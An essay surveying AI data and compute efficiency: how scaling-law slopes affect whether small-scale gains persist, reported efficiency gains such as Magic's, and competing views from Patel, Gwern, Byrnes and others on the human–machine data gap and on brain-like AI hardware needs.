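BabyLM and Slowrun measure data efficiency on about 100 million words or tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on more than 300,000 times as much text. A method that does well at the small scale may keep, increase or lose its advantage at the large one. One small experiment can't show which will happen, but experiments at several sizes give a rough answer because they show how fast the loss falls as text or computation grows.

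### Lower curves and steeper curves

Kim and colleagues, whose study inspired Slowrun, describe a training recipe's loss with a shortened Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/Dᵅ

Here D is the number of distinct tokens and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. The coefficient A sets how far the curve lies above E, and the exponent α (called β in the full formula) sets how steeply it falls. A method that only reduces A saves the same fraction of the data at every scale, while one that raises α saves a larger fraction as the amount of text grows.

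In a made-up example, ordinary training has an α of 0.3 and a loss of 2.0 above E on 100 million tokens. Two new methods each reduce this excess loss to 1.0. Method 1 keeps the α of 0.3, while Method 2 has a flatter curve, with an α of 0.2. The table shows the excess loss, with data efficiency relative to ordinary training in parentheses.

| Distinct tokens | Ordinary training | Method 1 | Method 2 |
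|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.00 | 1.00 (10x) | 1.00 (10x) |
| 10 billion | 0.50 | 0.25 (10x) | 0.40 (2.2x) |
| 1 trillion | 0.13 | 0.06 (10x) | 0.16 (0.5x) |
| 10 trillion | 0.06 | 0.03 (10x) | 0.10 (0.2x) |

The text grows 100,000-fold from the first row to the last. This divides the excess loss by about 32 (100,000^0.3) for ordinary training, but by only 10 (100,000^0.2) for Method 2. The two curves cross at about 100 billion tokens. At 10 trillion tokens, Method 2 uses nearly five times as much text as ordinary training needs to reach the same loss.

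In a contest on 100 million tokens, both new methods would score 10x. Such a contest could also lead people to overlook a good idea. If Method 2 were the established method and ordinary training were new, ordinary training would seem to need ten times as much data.

An algorithm may save more computation at large scale than at small scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A standard model might need 1.1 times as much computation as a mixture-of-experts model in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and 4 times as much in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

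### Which past improvements grew with scale

The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the best-documented case of a gain that grew with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of network at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reduce the excess loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. Extending the fitted curves gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 computing budgets. At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, even an early version of the transformer would have a 352-fold advantage.

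Another gain came from dividing the computing budget differently between model size and training text. A scaling law published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 led developers to spend most of a larger budget on a bigger model. Under the Chinchilla law of 2022, parameters and text should increase in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models, but at the 2023 budget Chinchilla's rule needs 3.7 times less computation. Researchers later traced the error in the 2020 law partly to the small size of the models behind it, so small experiments had misled developers.

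Most other changes improved efficiency by about the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested activation functions, normalization, optimizers and other components, and nearly all of them improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. When the team returned several components to their early form, the slope of the transformer's scaling curve stayed almost the same. The gains also overlapped, so the changes together improved efficiency 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs.

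In total, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. The two gains that grew with scale make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. This share depends on a long extrapolation. If the team used Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, its largest transformer took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. LSTMs have also had much less tuning at large sizes, and better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. But the two gains still accounted for most of the improvement when the team made the difference in slope 25% larger or smaller.

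Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. A growing advantage over an old baseline therefore doesn't prove that anyone has found a better method.

### Gains that fade, and how to spot them

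Developers seldom write about ideas they dropped, so less published evidence exists on improvements that faded at larger scale. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that many changes that improve tiny models do not improve big ones, but it doesn't name the changes.

Gains from better training text may shrink at larger scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined a model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text improved compute efficiency 12-fold and newer model recipes 3.7-fold. Patel and Han suspect that large models would benefit less from carefully chosen text because they have the capacity to learn from worse text too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to repeat many times.

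They think small experiments have the opposite bias for model design. Many design changes mattered mostly because they let developers train very large models without instability or running out of memory. Small models don't have these problems, so tests on them understate the value of these changes.

Researchers disagree about whether a breakthrough would be visible early. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article by a University of Chicago team, argues that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. A LessWrong commenter replied that researchers had first developed the three largest advances on the team's list at tiny scale.

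The LSTM experiments support the commenter's more optimistic view, because Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's steeper curve using only models with fewer than 30 million parameters. But they had the benefit of hindsight and years of work on transformer settings. An immature method might have a worse curve simply because nobody has yet learned how to tune it.

Magic already tests each proposed change by training three models across a hundredfold range of computation, and it keeps the change only if the fitted curve predicts a gain at full scale. A BabyLM or Slowrun entry would be much more informative if it included such a curve.

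### BabyLM and Slowrun methods with more text

BabyLM's two main tracks offer a crude test of how a gain changes with more training text. In 2025, the best GPT-BERT baseline beat GPT-2 on language tasks by 8.2 points with 10 million words and by 7.6 points with 100 million, so its lead hardly changed with ten times as much text. The lead may still shrink with a training set as large as a leading model's, because hiding different words on each pass probably helps less when a developer has enough text to use most of it only once.

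The results for looped networks are mixed. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, a looped model with 28 million parameters beat ordinary transformers on all three main tests after training on 10 million words. With 100 million words, a looped model with 124 million parameters still did better on grammar, but had a lower average score than an ordinary transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. A looped model with 404 million parameters regained the lead but used substantially more computation.

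Kim and colleagues tested their methods on four amounts of text, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. At each amount, the standard recipe would need at least five times as much data to match the estimated limit for very large ensembles. The fitted values of α for all their recipes lie between 0.23 and 0.24, and those of E between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes share the same α and E, the saving is constant:

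data efficiency = (A of the old recipe ÷ A of the new recipe)^(1/α)

With an α of 0.235, reducing A by about a third gives a fivefold saving. Kim and colleagues conclude that the advantage should persist with more text, though they call the analysis preliminary.

The prediction becomes very uncertain by 10 trillion tokens, which is 6,000 times the largest amount tested. A difference in α of 0.01 could change the fivefold saving to anywhere from about threefold to eightfold. Uncertainty about E matters even more. According to these fits, the standard recipe's loss at 10 trillion tokens would be only about 0.15 above E, and the fitted values of E differ by up to 0.07. If the new recipe had the higher E, its advantage could disappear. Kim and colleagues do have a theoretical reason to expect E to be the same for both recipes. With unlimited data and computation, every sufficiently good recipe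 should reach the same limit, which is the unpredictability of text itself.

Computation is a more immediate obstacle. The best Slowrun entry used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP on 100 million tokens. Scaling it to 10 trillion tokens, with the model growing in proportion, would multiply both the text and the parameters by 100,000. Computation would therefore rise 10-billion-fold, to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 30,000 times the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. Even the two-hour record, scaled up in the same way, would take more than 200 times as much computation as Astra. Developers could use milder versions of these methods, but those would save less data.

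### The improvement that a new method has to beat

Conventional AI keeps getting more efficient while researchers develop alternatives. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate is 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first companies to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

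These figures are for running a finished model. Part of the drop in price comes from competition and part from cheaper hardware. AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove both effects by looking only at open models and adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, which leaves an improvement of about threefold a year.

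The price of running a model can fall while the FLOP needed to train it rises. A smaller model trained for longer needs more computation to reach a given loss, but each answer costs less. Patel and Han note that developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends for their size.

Estimates vary widely for how quickly the training computation needed for a given performance falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that it halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year, and a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for tenfold or more a year.

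MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, about 60-fold a year. It tracks the smallest amount of training computation any model has used to reach a level of capability that AI had already achieved. Developers can train such models on the output of stronger ones, so the estimate may omit some of the computation behind their abilities.

If the efficiency of conventional training grows threefold a year, it reaches ten times today's level in about two years. If it grows tenfold a year, it gets there in one year. Suppose a new method is ten times as efficient as today's models but takes three years to reach large scale. By then, conventional training would be 27 to 1,000 times as efficient as it is now. The new method could stay ahead if it benefited from the same improvements. Better training text would probably help it, since Patel and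 Han found that gains from data were mostly independent of the model recipe. But refinements to the transformer might not transfer to a very different kind of learner.

The pace may also have increased in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and at a rate of about 0.156 a year after that. The figures don't separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods, so larger computing budgets could account for some of the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. In that case, much of the acceleration would be a one-time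 catch-up.

### Magic's fiftyfold saving

Magic, a small company that builds models for programming and AI research, reported in September 2026 that one of its models matched the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (the model before reinforcement learning) with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. The run took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $500,000. Magic also reported that a run ten times as large, which cost about $4 million, achieved a lower loss than the leading open base models.

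Magic fitted a curve to its own runs and calculated how much less computation its recipe would need to match each open model:

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29x | 48x | 31x | 47x |
| Research papers | 24x | 45x | 41x | 35x |
| Solutions to math problems | 72x | 127x | 58x | 15x |

The comparison uses bits per byte, a form of loss that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens. The test documents included code from Magic and other startups, recent papers with few citations, and solutions to private math problems. Kimi K3 wrote the solutions, and Magic kept those with correct answers. Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its own training text. It couldn't check the other models' training text, but any overlap there would have favored those models.

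The choice of subjects favors Magic, which emphasizes code and AI research in training and gives low priority to subjects such as local news and sports. An open model was more efficient on some of the 167 subjects Magic tested. A developer can lower the loss on code by training on more code and less of everything else, without finding a more efficient way to learn. The size of the advantage also depends on the baseline. Magic says that Kimi K3, whose base model was not available for testing, appears to be 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Against K3, the 31-fold advantage on code would shrink to about 12-fold.

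Magic reveals little about its method. It attributes the result to the multiplied effects of tens of changes to the model's architecture, optimizer, training objective and choice of data. The method still relies on large-scale pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, so the result shows how much more efficient the current paradigm can become and is not evidence for a different one.

The report also doesn't show data efficiency, because Magic discloses the total FLOP but not the number of parameters or tokens. If the model that matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same number of active parameters, it trained on about 540 billion tokens, or 4,000 childhoods of language. If it had a tenth as many, it trained on ten times as much text.

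Pretraining loss also leaves out the second stage of training. Kaplan notes that it helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In Magic's test on 400 private competition math problems, the Magic model that had matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro on loss solved 31% after a short run of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's finished model solved 65%, and Magic's larger model solved 72%. DeepSeek's model had presumably received far more reinforcement learning, so its 34-point lead over the smaller Magic model doesn't show that Magic's pretraining was worse.

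## What the gap between people and machines is taken to show

Frank estimated in 2023 that language models receive a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as people do. He listed three possible reasons why people manage with less: evolution may have equipped children with useful knowledge or ways of learning, children see and touch the things that words describe, and they learn much of their language in conversation. Differences in testing may also account for some of the gap. Later writers have added two explanations, brain size and an undiscovered learning method.

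How much computation a more efficient kind of AI would need depends on what explains the gap. Steven Byrnes thinks the brain uses an undiscovered method that could run on a single gaming chip. A 2026 essay on LessWrong attributes most of the gap to familiar causes and concludes that closing the rest will generally take more computation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people learn on a different scaling curve from today's models but doesn't estimate how much computation that would take. The writer Gwern suspects that ordinary neural networks would generalize as people do if developers made them far larger and trained them on far less text.

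### Patel: new skills still take vast data

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Patel argues as follows:

1. A person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The difference is close to a millionfold.
2. Pretraining does not make the next skill cheap. An educated person can learn a programming language without a hundred professors, but developers pay hundreds of experts to write sample solutions and grading guides for each skill they want a model to have.
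3. Progress has come mainly from more and better data. Reinforcement learning is itself a way to make data, because it spends computation on finding successful attempts and then trains the model on them.
4. Larger models cannot close the gap, since by the Chinchilla law even infinite size would cut the data needed only about tenfold. People must therefore be on a different scaling curve.

The millionfold figure is at the top of Patel's range, since a model would have to be trained on 200 trillion tokens to reach it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about a sixth of that.

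To support the third step, Patel cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't copy its training settings that way. The short lag is weak evidence about what put the leader ahead, because a model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including any better learning method. Competitors could therefore catch up by training on those answers even if a better learning method had put the leader ahead. Patel and Han's experiments are better support, since newer text improved compute efficiency about three times as much as newer model recipes did.

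The second step has drawn the most direct objection. In a Hacker News thread titled *The sample efficiency black hole* (crescit_eundo, 2026), the commenter orbital-decay argued that Patel compares the wrong things. The commenter likens an educated person learning a programming language to in-context learning in a model, and says that in-context learning does teach models new programming languages, though it is crude and suffers from the usual problems with long prompts.

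The ARC-AGI-3 results strengthen this objection. Within months of Patel's essay, GPT-6 Astra was learning the hidden games efficiently with no change to its weights and no expert solutions to those games. If it had practiced on many similar games, though, the result would fit Patel's account. The games are also small enough for a model to keep what it learns in its notes, which might not be possible for a job that takes a person months to learn. Patel's claim looks weak for short, self-contained tasks but remains plausible for skills that take weeks of practice.

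Heavy spending on expert data also doesn't prove that models are slow to learn, because a skill that developers train into the weights is available in every later session, while a user has to teach a skill again in each new prompt. Patel himself points out that developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so even very inefficient learning can be profitable. He expects AI to automate many common office tasks without learning as efficiently as people do.

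Patel's stronger examples involve physical skills. A person can learn to control a humanoid robot remotely within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended work. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager needs to learn to drive, even if the teenager's first sixteen years count as training data.

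The LessWrong essay attributes much of that difference to the size of the car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), or about 4,700 for each of those parameters. The explanation is plausible because a model that is very small for its training data can gain much more than tenfold from extra parameters. Testing it would require training a much larger driving model on much less driving.

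### The case for familiar causes

The LessWrong essay covers more than driving. Its argument has five premises:

1. Most comparisons set a person with years of experience against a network that starts from random weights.
2. A child's senses supply more information than a leading model's training text contains.
3. The brain is larger than any current model, and larger models need less data.
4. People practice in imagination, using what they have learned about how the world works. Today's training methods for language models make little use of this.
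5. Most of the remaining ways to learn more from each example cost extra computation.

The essay concludes that the gap is no reason to expect anyone to train a general AI on home hardware. It also rejects the opposite conclusion, that deep learning lacks some major ingredient and so general AI must be far away. Frank's explanations closely match the first two premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

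### Evolution and earlier learning

Frank describes two versions of the idea that evolution gives children a head start. Some researchers think infants are born with basic knowledge of objects, agents and events. Others think the brain's structure only guides learning, so that children develop such knowledge quickly.

Dubey and colleagues tested how much adults rely on what they already know in a 2018 experiment with a simple platform game. They made several versions of the game, each of which removed a different kind of familiar cue:

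- Plain blocks replaced recognizable objects such as keys, ladders and monsters.
- Extra blocks made it harder to tell which objects mattered.
- Background textures hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use.
- Objects that worked in the same way no longer looked alike.
- The whole game was turned by 90 degrees, so gravity pulled sideways.

Several of these changes slowed people substantially. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, the time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorizing moves. A reinforcement-learning agent, tested on a smaller related game, was largely unaffected when objects were no longer meaningful or surfaces no longer looked usable, because it had no prior knowledge of what things like ladders are for. It did slow down when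 similar objects no longer looked alike.

The experiment is good evidence that prior knowledge accounts for much of people's speed at new games. Even in the hardest version, players kept a great deal of it, including their eyesight, their sense of space and the expectation that objects persist. But the experiment does not show where this knowledge came from. Some of it, such as the fact that keys open doors, has to be learned. If players learned it in childhood, they did so from one childhood's experience, and how they learned so efficiently still needs an explanation.

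The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have supplied directly. The genome has about three billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only part of it concerns the brain. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be about 2,000 times as large. Patel concludes that evolution cannot have stored anything like a pretrained model, and probably supplied good settings and goals for learning instead. orbital-decay answers that parents and surroundings also carry information, and that evolution had a vast amount of computation for compressing its results. The genome could well contain a compact way of learning, but it is too small to hold a large stock of facts.

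Compact priors can help a model learn. In a 2026 experiment that the LessWrong essay describes, Lee and colleagues first trained a transformer on artificial grids in which each cell changes according to a simple local rule. The rule differed between sequences, so the network had to infer it from the sequence so far. Training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and it helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. A short program can generate such grids, so a genome might hold something equally useful. But the gain is tiny compared with the hundred-thousandfold gap between people and machines.

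Hand-written knowledge has helped more with learning games. A commenter on the essay cites earlier research in which a program given basic concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people. This supports the view that priors matter, but does not show how a general learner could acquire them from a child's experience.

### Sights, sounds and touch

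The comparison between a child's sensory experience and a model's training text depends on what one counts. The table uses the essay's estimate of 200 million waking seconds by age twelve. It compares each total with 40 trillion tokens of text, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits at 4 bits per token.

| What is counted | Bits by age twelve | Multiple of the text |
|---|---|---|
| All signals from the eyes, in Yann LeCun's 2024 estimate | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 200 |
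| The same signals, in the essay's corrected estimate | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 15 |
| All senses except sight, if sight supplies 99% of the total | 2.4 × 10¹³ | 0.15 |
| What the brain can process, at 10 to 99 bits a second | 2 × 10⁹ to 2 × 10¹⁰ | about 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Depending on the measure, a child gets far more information than a language model or far less. LeCun, an AI researcher, assumed that each optic nerve fiber carries 80 bits a second. The essay uses 10 bits a second, based on measurements of guinea-pig eyes, and allows for the overlap in what the two eyes see. The 99% is Byrnes's rough figure, and the processing rate comes from orbital-decay.

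Byrnes, like Patel, thinks people who lack a sense are the better guide to how much sensory information matters. People who are blind from birth miss nearly all of the sensory information in the essay's estimate, and deafblind people miss even more, yet both groups do about as well as anyone else at tasks that don't directly require the missing senses. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also count the images and video in a leading model's training data.

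*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern's proposal for a different way of training, also objects that most sensory data is redundant. A person sitting in a room looking at a screen receives millions of bits a second but learns little from them. Attempts to measure the useful content of a picture usually give the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

These arguments rule out sheer volume as the main explanation. They are weaker against Frank's idea that children understand words by connecting them with the world, because deafblind people can make such connections through touch. So far, experiments with models have not supported that idea. Neither pictures in BabyLM nor head-camera video in BabyView improved language learning, but both kinds of data leave out most of what a child can do with an object.

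### Conversation and choice

Adults often simplify what they say to children and respond to what the children say, whereas a model in pretraining reads text that nobody wrote for it. Frank takes the success of ChatGPT, which learned to converse partly through feedback from people, as some support for the importance of interaction. But ChatGPT got that feedback after pretraining on an enormous corpus, so its success does not show that interaction can replace such a corpus. In BabyLM's 2025 teacher-feedback track, the winning model scored slightly below an ordinary GPT-2 that had no teacher.

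Children can also choose what to learn. They ask about things they do not know and get corrections for their own mistakes. In theory, a learner that always picked the most informative example could need exponentially fewer examples, enough to explain the whole gap. Gwern doubts that children come close to this. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and their exploration of a new game looks largely random. Slowrun's models improved over hundreds of passes through the same text, so repetition is not always wasteful, but it is very different from choosing the most informative new example.

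orbital-decay gives culture much of the credit for human intelligence. Generations of mathematicians compressed their discoveries into ideas that a student can now learn in a few years, and a prehistoric person with the same brain would have found modern mathematics much harder. Language models read the same textbooks, however, and far more of them. Culture explains why modern people know so much, but not why they need fewer books than a model does.

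### Size and imagined practice

The brain has about 15 times as many synapses as the rumored number of parameters in Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. By the infinite-size calculation, this difference in size could explain only a small part of the gap, although Slowrun's best entries have already exceeded the limit it gives. The calculation also measures how well a model predicts the next token, which may be the wrong standard for people. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, appears to predict text better than people do, although people understand it much better.

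The essay's other main candidate is imagined practice. Reinforcement-learning agents such as Dreamer and EfficientZero learn video games from relatively little real play by practicing inside a learned model of the game.

Byrnes replies that imagined practice still counts as practice. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and similar board games by playing some 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the other 39,999,900, he would still regard 40 million as the important number, because people do not play that many games in their heads either. To play that many, a person who spent every waking second of a twelve-year childhood on chess would have to finish a game every five seconds. People also pay less attention to their surroundings while they imagine or remember something, so imagined experience partly replaces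 real experience. A commenter suggested that the brain might run unconscious simulations much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible.

His objection is strong when the comparison is of total experience. It matters less to a developer with little real data and plenty of computation, because imagined practice can help the developer's system whether or not people learn that way.

Known methods do tend to trade extra computation for data, which is the essay's fifth premise. In a 2025 paper on synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a training corpus and taught a model to write one from the other. They then added new documents written by this model to the training text. The method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement expected from 20 times as much original text, but it needed extra computation for the search, the second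 model and the writing. Slowrun's best entry increased computation even more, by a factor of around 400, to save about 92% of the data.

The essay acknowledges exceptions, such as the artificial grids, which reduced both the text and the computation needed for a given result. A survey of existing techniques also can't establish how much computation a technique that nobody has invented would need, and Byrnes's concern is about such a technique.

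### Gwern: larger networks and less text

Gwern thinks the network's size and how developers train it could explain the gap without a new kind of learner. Gwern proposes training a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on roughly as much text as BabyLM allows.

It builds on an effect called grokking. Researchers train a small network on simple arithmetic, and it soon memorizes every training example while getting nearly all new ones wrong. If they keep training it for long enough, it sometimes begins to get the new ones right as well. It has replaced its memorized answers with a general method. Gwern wants to produce the same change across many skills at once:

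1. Developers choose a small set of very varied text and remove repetition, so that memorizing any one passage helps little with the rest.
2. They raise and lower the learning rate in cycles, as in Slowrun's q0. Memorized details depend on precise parameter values, so the large updates in each cycle destroy them. A general rule works across a wider range of values and is more likely to survive.
3. They repeat the cycle many times. The enormous number of parameters gives the network smooth routes from one solution to another, where a smaller network might get stuck.

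Gwern calls a network's jump to a better solution "catapulting". A network that learns this way would perform poorly and remember little for most of its training. Gwern compares this to people, who forget most of what they read yet generalize well, while language models can repeat a page of text and then make a baffling mistake. Gwern also takes the fact that some savants have extraordinary memories but struggle with abstract ideas as a sign that memorizing gets in the way of understanding. These parallels are suggestive at best, since many other differences between people and networks could explain them.

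Training the proposed model would take less total computation than its size suggests. One pass over 130 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, under 1% of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro used in pretraining, and a hundred passes would take nearly as much as that pretraining. Memory is the greater obstacle, because at two bytes each the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 2,500 H100 chips. Gwern also expects the training to require many sequential steps, so a larger cluster would not speed it up much.

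Gwern suggests some tests that need much less compute. One would test models on only the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems. Researchers would train models of several sizes with ordinary and cyclic schedules and compare how quickly errors on these problems fall with scale. The cyclic schedule would pass if errors fell faster, even if it did worse on average problems. Researchers could then inspect the network to check whether it had learned a real algorithm. Gwern's examples of weak arithmetic come from GPT-4 and similar models, so a test today might need harder problems.

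Another test uses adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misidentify them. Some theory suggests that image networks are at least 100 times too small to resist such changes. Gwern predicts that catapulting could make even a small network resistant if it found the right solution. A researcher could try this on one chip with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Gwern knows of no other theory that predicts such an improvement from a long run with an unusual learning-rate schedule, so a clear success would be good evidence for the idea.

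Failure would be harder to interpret, because the theory predicts poor results until late in training, so a supporter could always ask for a longer run. Slowrun's q0 is a partial test, and its loss fell steadily, with no sudden jump in ability. But q0's models have only about 18 parameters per distinct token, while Gwern's full-size network would have about 770,000, so Slowrun is still far from the proposed conditions.

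### Byrnes: a learning method nobody has found

Byrnes bases his case on what the brain can do:

1. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units, and it starts out knowing almost nothing.
2. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome that has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The core of the algorithm must therefore be fairly simple.
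3. With this one design, people invented farming, science and computers, none of which evolution had prepared them for.
4. No existing AI algorithm can do the same, so an important learning method remains undiscovered.

Byrnes uses driving to test the last step. He accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's practice with all of Waymo's data, because the teenager already has years of experience. So he imagines giving a general-purpose learning algorithm equivalent experience, such as eighteen years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, and that if one could, somebody would have used it instead of building self-driving cars the hard way.

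This is the best reply to the argument from priors, because it also gives the machine experience comparable to a childhood. The essay's author partly agrees, and thinks researchers still lack some ideas about how to learn a model of the world that transfers to new situations. But the author sees a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That version would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. Nobody has run the experiment, possibly because of its cost.

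Gwern doubts that biology contains a better algorithm. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that neurons could plausibly follow, and none has beaten backpropagation. Human brains look much like enlarged primate brains, while some birds are impressively intelligent with far less brain tissue. ARC Prize's tests of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model also support his doubt, since the model's brain-inspired division into fast and slow modules contributed little. Byrnes can answer that all these attempts copied the wrong things, because neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do. The failed imitations are therefore only modest evidence against his view.

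Progress in language models is a bigger problem for his argument. In 2025, Byrnes expected them to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines or programming libraries. He also gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution nobody had found. A proof was produced with AI in November 2026. Language models can evidently contribute much more to new discoveries than he expected, and they might help find the method he predicts. Byrnes has said this would not change his main concern, which is what happens after somebody finds it.

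Even if he is right that a method is missing, his argument doesn't establish when it will be discovered. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks current AI lacks something fundamental and concludes that general AI is not close.

### How little hardware a brain-like method might need

Byrnes's hardware estimate is a separate argument. In the discussion beneath the LessWrong essay, he wrote that data efficiency is not his main reason for expecting a small computing requirement, though it has some influence. He starts instead from how much computation the brain does. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives his reasoning:

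1. Carlsmith estimated that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals pass through the brain's synapses each second. Byrnes thinks the evidence favors 10¹³ to 10¹⁴.
2. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. Byrnes thinks one is enough.
3. A program that carried out the brain's algorithm directly would need much less computation than one that simulated neurons. Byrnes suggests a further reduction of perhaps 100-fold, without a detailed justification.
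4. He therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip can perform about 8 × 10¹³.

Byrnes illustrates the third step with an analogy to programs that imitate the Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990. A nearly perfect imitation had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, while rougher ones had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines. He gives a 75% chance that, about three years after researchers learn how to build a human-level AI, one high-end gaming computer from 2023 will be enough to run it.

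In his report for the funder Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith also judged the arguments for lower computation figures stronger than those for higher ones. But his preferred figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is ten times Byrnes's upper limit. A commenter on Byrnes's estimate objected that gaming chips reach their top speed only on dense blocks of numbers, whereas most of the brain's connections are inactive at any moment. The commenter estimated that a brain model would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second on such a chip.

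The argument is also weak on memory. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the RTX 4090 could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a savant who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The new limit is more than four times the chip's 24 gigabytes of memory, and the chip could read that much only ten times a second. Byrnes kept his overall estimate. Most people remember far less than Peek did, so a human-level AI might still fit in the chip's memory, but with much less room to spare.

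Byrnes says the most likely way he could be badly wrong is that researchers miss an important principle of how the brain works and make up for it with brute force. The first brain-like systems might then need far more hardware than the method eventually requires.

Byrnes also bases his estimate for training on people. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. If Byrnes's ratio applied to a brain-like AI, training it would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP (20 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second), less than 1/1,500 of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anthropic gives as a limit for most of its 2026 models.

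One gaming chip would take about 24 years to do that much computation. Byrnes expects developers to parallelize the work and finish in perhaps two weeks, which would take around 130 H100 chips. At the price Q Labs paid for its first Slowrun entry, the run would cost about $85,000. Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithm probably needs far less computation than his upper limit, as it would have to for a single gaming chip to finish training in a reasonable time.

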